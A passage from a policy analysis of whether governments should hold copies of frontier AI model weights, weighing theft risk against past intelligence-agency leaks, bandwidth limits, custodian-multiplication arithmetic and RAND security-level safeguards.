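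The assumption about how well agencies would guard weights is the weakest part of the argument. The CIA's task force reported in 2017, and networks built for AI since then may be more secure. The leaks came from the NSA and the CIA, so Los Alamos's record with secrets would need its own study. The known cases include only thefts that came to light, so they show that such losses happen but not how often.

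Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is modest, because any custodian may lose what it holds. Whether to give a state the weights also depends on how much harm a loss would do and whether the weights would be safer if only the company held them.

### Whether weights are too large to steal

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 2.1 terabytes. That is well within the CIA task force's estimate that the agency lost between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data, though it is about twice the one terabyte mentioned at Schulte's trial.

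Copying 2.1 terabytes over a connection that carries one gigabit a second takes about 4.7 hours, so an employee could do it overnight. Copying it to a portable drive that writes one gigabyte a second would take 35 minutes. A thief can also shrink the file by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up about 525 gigabytes and usually still works, though somewhat less well.

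The large size of model weights helps a defender who controls how fast data can leave. RAND recommends hardware limits on the output rate, starting at the fourth of its five security levels. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on the bandwidth out of the "weight enclave", their term for the isolated system that holds the weights. The limit would still apply if an intruder had defeated every other protection.

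If the designers want a full copy to take at least a year, the connection can carry no more than about 530,000 bits a second, or roughly 67,000 characters of plain text. That is enough for about 330 people to receive answers at once, at 200 characters a second each, but far too little for a service like GenAI.mil, which is open to more than three million people. The compressed copy would also get out in three months, so designers have to base the limit on the smallest version worth stealing.

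RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would prevent theft without hindering legitimate work, and others thought they would be ineffective and harmful. Based on the arithmetic, the answer seems to depend largely on the number of users. A research group could probably work under a strict limit, but an army could not.

Hacking tools lack this protection. The Shadow Brokers' first archive, at nearly 300 megabytes, would pass through the same connection in about 75 minutes.

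### What a thief could do with them

Stolen weights have no equivalent of a patch. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The same is true of stolen weights, and RAND warns that anyone who has the weights can easily use the model without the restrictions its developer imposed.

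A model that is good at finding flaws could also give whoever has it new exploits as software makers patch the old ones. Attackers who obtained such a model could search for flaws in any software they chose, whereas the EternalBlue leak gave them one way into Windows. Defenders could use the same model to search their own code first, but many software users would still patch late.

Patching also protects fewer people than it could, since attackers were still using EternalBlue to break into machines years after Microsoft released its fix. Model weights go out of date, and a thief with last year's model may face defenders with a newer one. The difference between a leaked exploit and leaked weights is therefore real but smaller than it first seems.

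The theft of model weights would be much harder to detect than the theft of cyber tools. Security companies discovered Buckeye's tools, Jian and Coruna because the attackers had to run them against other people's machines. A thief can run a model in a private data centre, where no outsider will see it. Hardly any of the ways in which the known losses came to light would reveal a quiet theft of weights by a foreign service.

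The main consolation is that leaked weights take a lot of hardware to run. Just holding a 2.1-terabyte model would take at least 21 chips with 100 gigabytes of fast memory each, and the computation would need more memory. Few individuals own that much equipment, although a company or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent it. WannaCry's makers needed only ordinary computers, so a public leak of weights would probably arm fewer people at first than the Shadow Brokers' leak did. The hardware would hardly hinder a major state, which already has data centres and is the thief most likely to succeed.

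### Whether states would be better guardians than companies

Supporters of state custody can reply that an AI company is a poor place for a secret of this importance. RAND's five security levels offer a way to compare. Each is the protection needed against a stronger kind of attacker:

| Level | Attackers that the protection should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
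| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In *Security*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, a specialist estimated that most frontier companies were finishing security level 2 or moving towards level 3, and that a few might have begun on level 4. This was a personal estimate, since companies do not publish such assessments. If it is right, a foreign intelligence service that made a real effort could probably steal weights from most of them.

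States have security advantages that companies lack. They can vet staff with legal powers no employer has, their counterintelligence services may learn of a plot from sources abroad, and they have buildings designed to block eavesdropping. Thiergart and colleagues base their rules for buildings on the government's standard for handling intelligence. They describe their scheme for vetting staff as the strongest approximation a private company can manage, and leave open whether it is enough. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

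Hackers have also stolen secrets from companies. RAND's examples of breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security include Google, which lost trade secrets in an attack that became public in 2010, and Microsoft, which confirmed in 2022 that the Lapsus$ group had stolen source code. The same list includes the American intelligence agencies. Google and Microsoft now supply AI to the Pentagon, so the government would still be exposed to their security weaknesses if it took its own copy of the model weights.

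Government vetting has limits too. Martin, Pho and Schulte all had clearances, and Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before he stole from Trenchant.

The government can share most of its advantages with a company without holding the weights. It could vet the company's staff, warn the company about particular spies, lend it a secure building and test its defences. State custody would be an improvement if it replaced a badly protected copy, but none of the current American arrangements does that, because the company keeps its own copy to serve other customers.

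### How custodians multiply the risk

RAND treats stealing an extra, less secure copy as an attack method in its own right, because a thief needs only one copy. The risk grows with the number of custodians and the time they hold the weights. If each custodian has the same independent chance *p* of losing the weights in any given year, the chance that *n* custodians all keep them for *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*nt*), and the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

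Frontier model weights could realistically have five custodians: an AI company, its cloud provider, a contractor that runs a classified network and two agencies. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of losing the weights in any year, the chance of at least one loss over five years would be 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40 percent, compared with about 10 percent for a single custodian.

| Assumed chance of loss per custodian per year | One custodian, five years | Five custodians, five years |
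|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 12% |
| 1% | 5% | 22% |
| 2% | 10% | 40% |
| 5% | 23% | 72% |

The 2 percent and the other rates are invented, and the known cases are not enough to estimate real ones. The table shows how the risk changes with the number of copies, and that pattern holds for any reasonable rate.

The formula also assumes that custodians are equally careful and that their losses are independent. If the same flaw or spy could reach several of them, the chance of at least one loss would be lower than the formula gives. If some custodians are less careful than others, the weakest one is the main problem. Suppose four custodians each have a 0.5 percent chance of loss a year and a fifth has a 5 percent chance. The chance of at least one loss over five years is 30 percent, compared with less than 10 percent without the fifth.

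Some parts of the government would be weak custodians of model weights. The centre that tests AI models for the US government has a budget of $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has had recent departures, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It could probably do much of its testing by connecting to the company's servers, so it would not need to protect its own copy.

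Giving a government a copy of the weights could reduce the total risk of loss, but only if the government's help in protecting the company's copy outweighs the risk to its own. If the company alone has a 2 percent chance of loss a year, and the government's help cuts that to 1 percent while its own copy also carries 1 percent, the total stays almost the same, at just under 10 percent over five years. The same help without a government copy would bring the five-year risk down to about 5 percent.

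### Safeguards for the failures on record

The protections that RAND and Thiergart and colleagues propose for model weights cover most of the kinds of failure that occurred at the NSA, the CIA and Trenchant.

| What went wrong | Proposed safeguard | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DevLAN's users shared administrator passwords | Restrict account sharing and require a second proof of identity | RAND, level 1 |
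| Martin and Pho kept files at home | Store weights only on servers, never on personal devices | RAND, level 2 |
| The CIA's backups held everybody's work | Control and monitor every copy | RAND, level 2 |
| Schulte could open the backups alone | Require two people to approve sensitive actions, for example by splitting a key between them | RAND, level 3; Thiergart and colleagues |
| Nobody monitored DevLAN | Detect unusual behaviour automatically and have people review sensitive activity | RAND, level 3 |
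| CIA offices did not combine their warnings about staff | Run one insider programme across security, legal and personnel offices, with power to suspend access | RAND, level 3; Thiergart and colleagues |
| DevLAN met every CIA requirement | Have testers try to steal the weights | RAND, level 4 |
| Schulte deleted the logs | Protect logs in hardware | RAND, level 4 |
| Williams copied code to a portable drive | Ban devices near the weights and limit how fast data can leave | RAND, level 4; Thiergart and colleagues |
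| The NSA left server racks unlocked | Supervise everybody who enters, with two authorised people always present | RAND, level 5; Thiergart and colleagues |

Six of the ten safeguards belong to the three lowest levels. DevLAN would have failed at level 1, which is meant to stop amateurs. The hacking unit had put speed ahead of such precautions. RAND expects level 4 to reduce productivity more than the lower levels do, so an agency in a hurry to use AI would be tempted to do the same. The NSA still had not finished introducing two-person access years after it had planned to, so a promise to adopt a safeguard is poor evidence that it will be in place when the weights arrive.

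Classified status alone is also not enough. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build their standard on the Pentagon's Impact Level 6, so they evidently regard those requirements as a starting point. Their organisation wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on buildings and hardware that take years to prepare, but the Pentagon is already deploying models.

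These safeguards would not prevent some of the failures. Williams ran his company's office and oversaw the inquiry into his own theft. A two-person rule is less useful when the second person works for the first, so the second should answer to a different organisation, perhaps the company that made the model. Under the draft standard, operators should also move large files between enclaves on encrypted physical media. This avoids a fast network connection that an intruder could use, but it puts the weights on a portable drive again, and their security then depends on keeping the drive and the key apart.

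Confidential computing is the most promising safeguard for a state that needs a copy of the weights. The chip decrypts the weights only internally, so even the computer's administrators cannot read them. A company could then install a model on a government network and keep control of the keys, and an insider who copied the files would get nothing usable. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor to help isolate their memory, and the makers of commercial chips do not claim to protect them against physical attack. Both an insider with time alone in the machine room and the government that owns the building could carry out such an attack.
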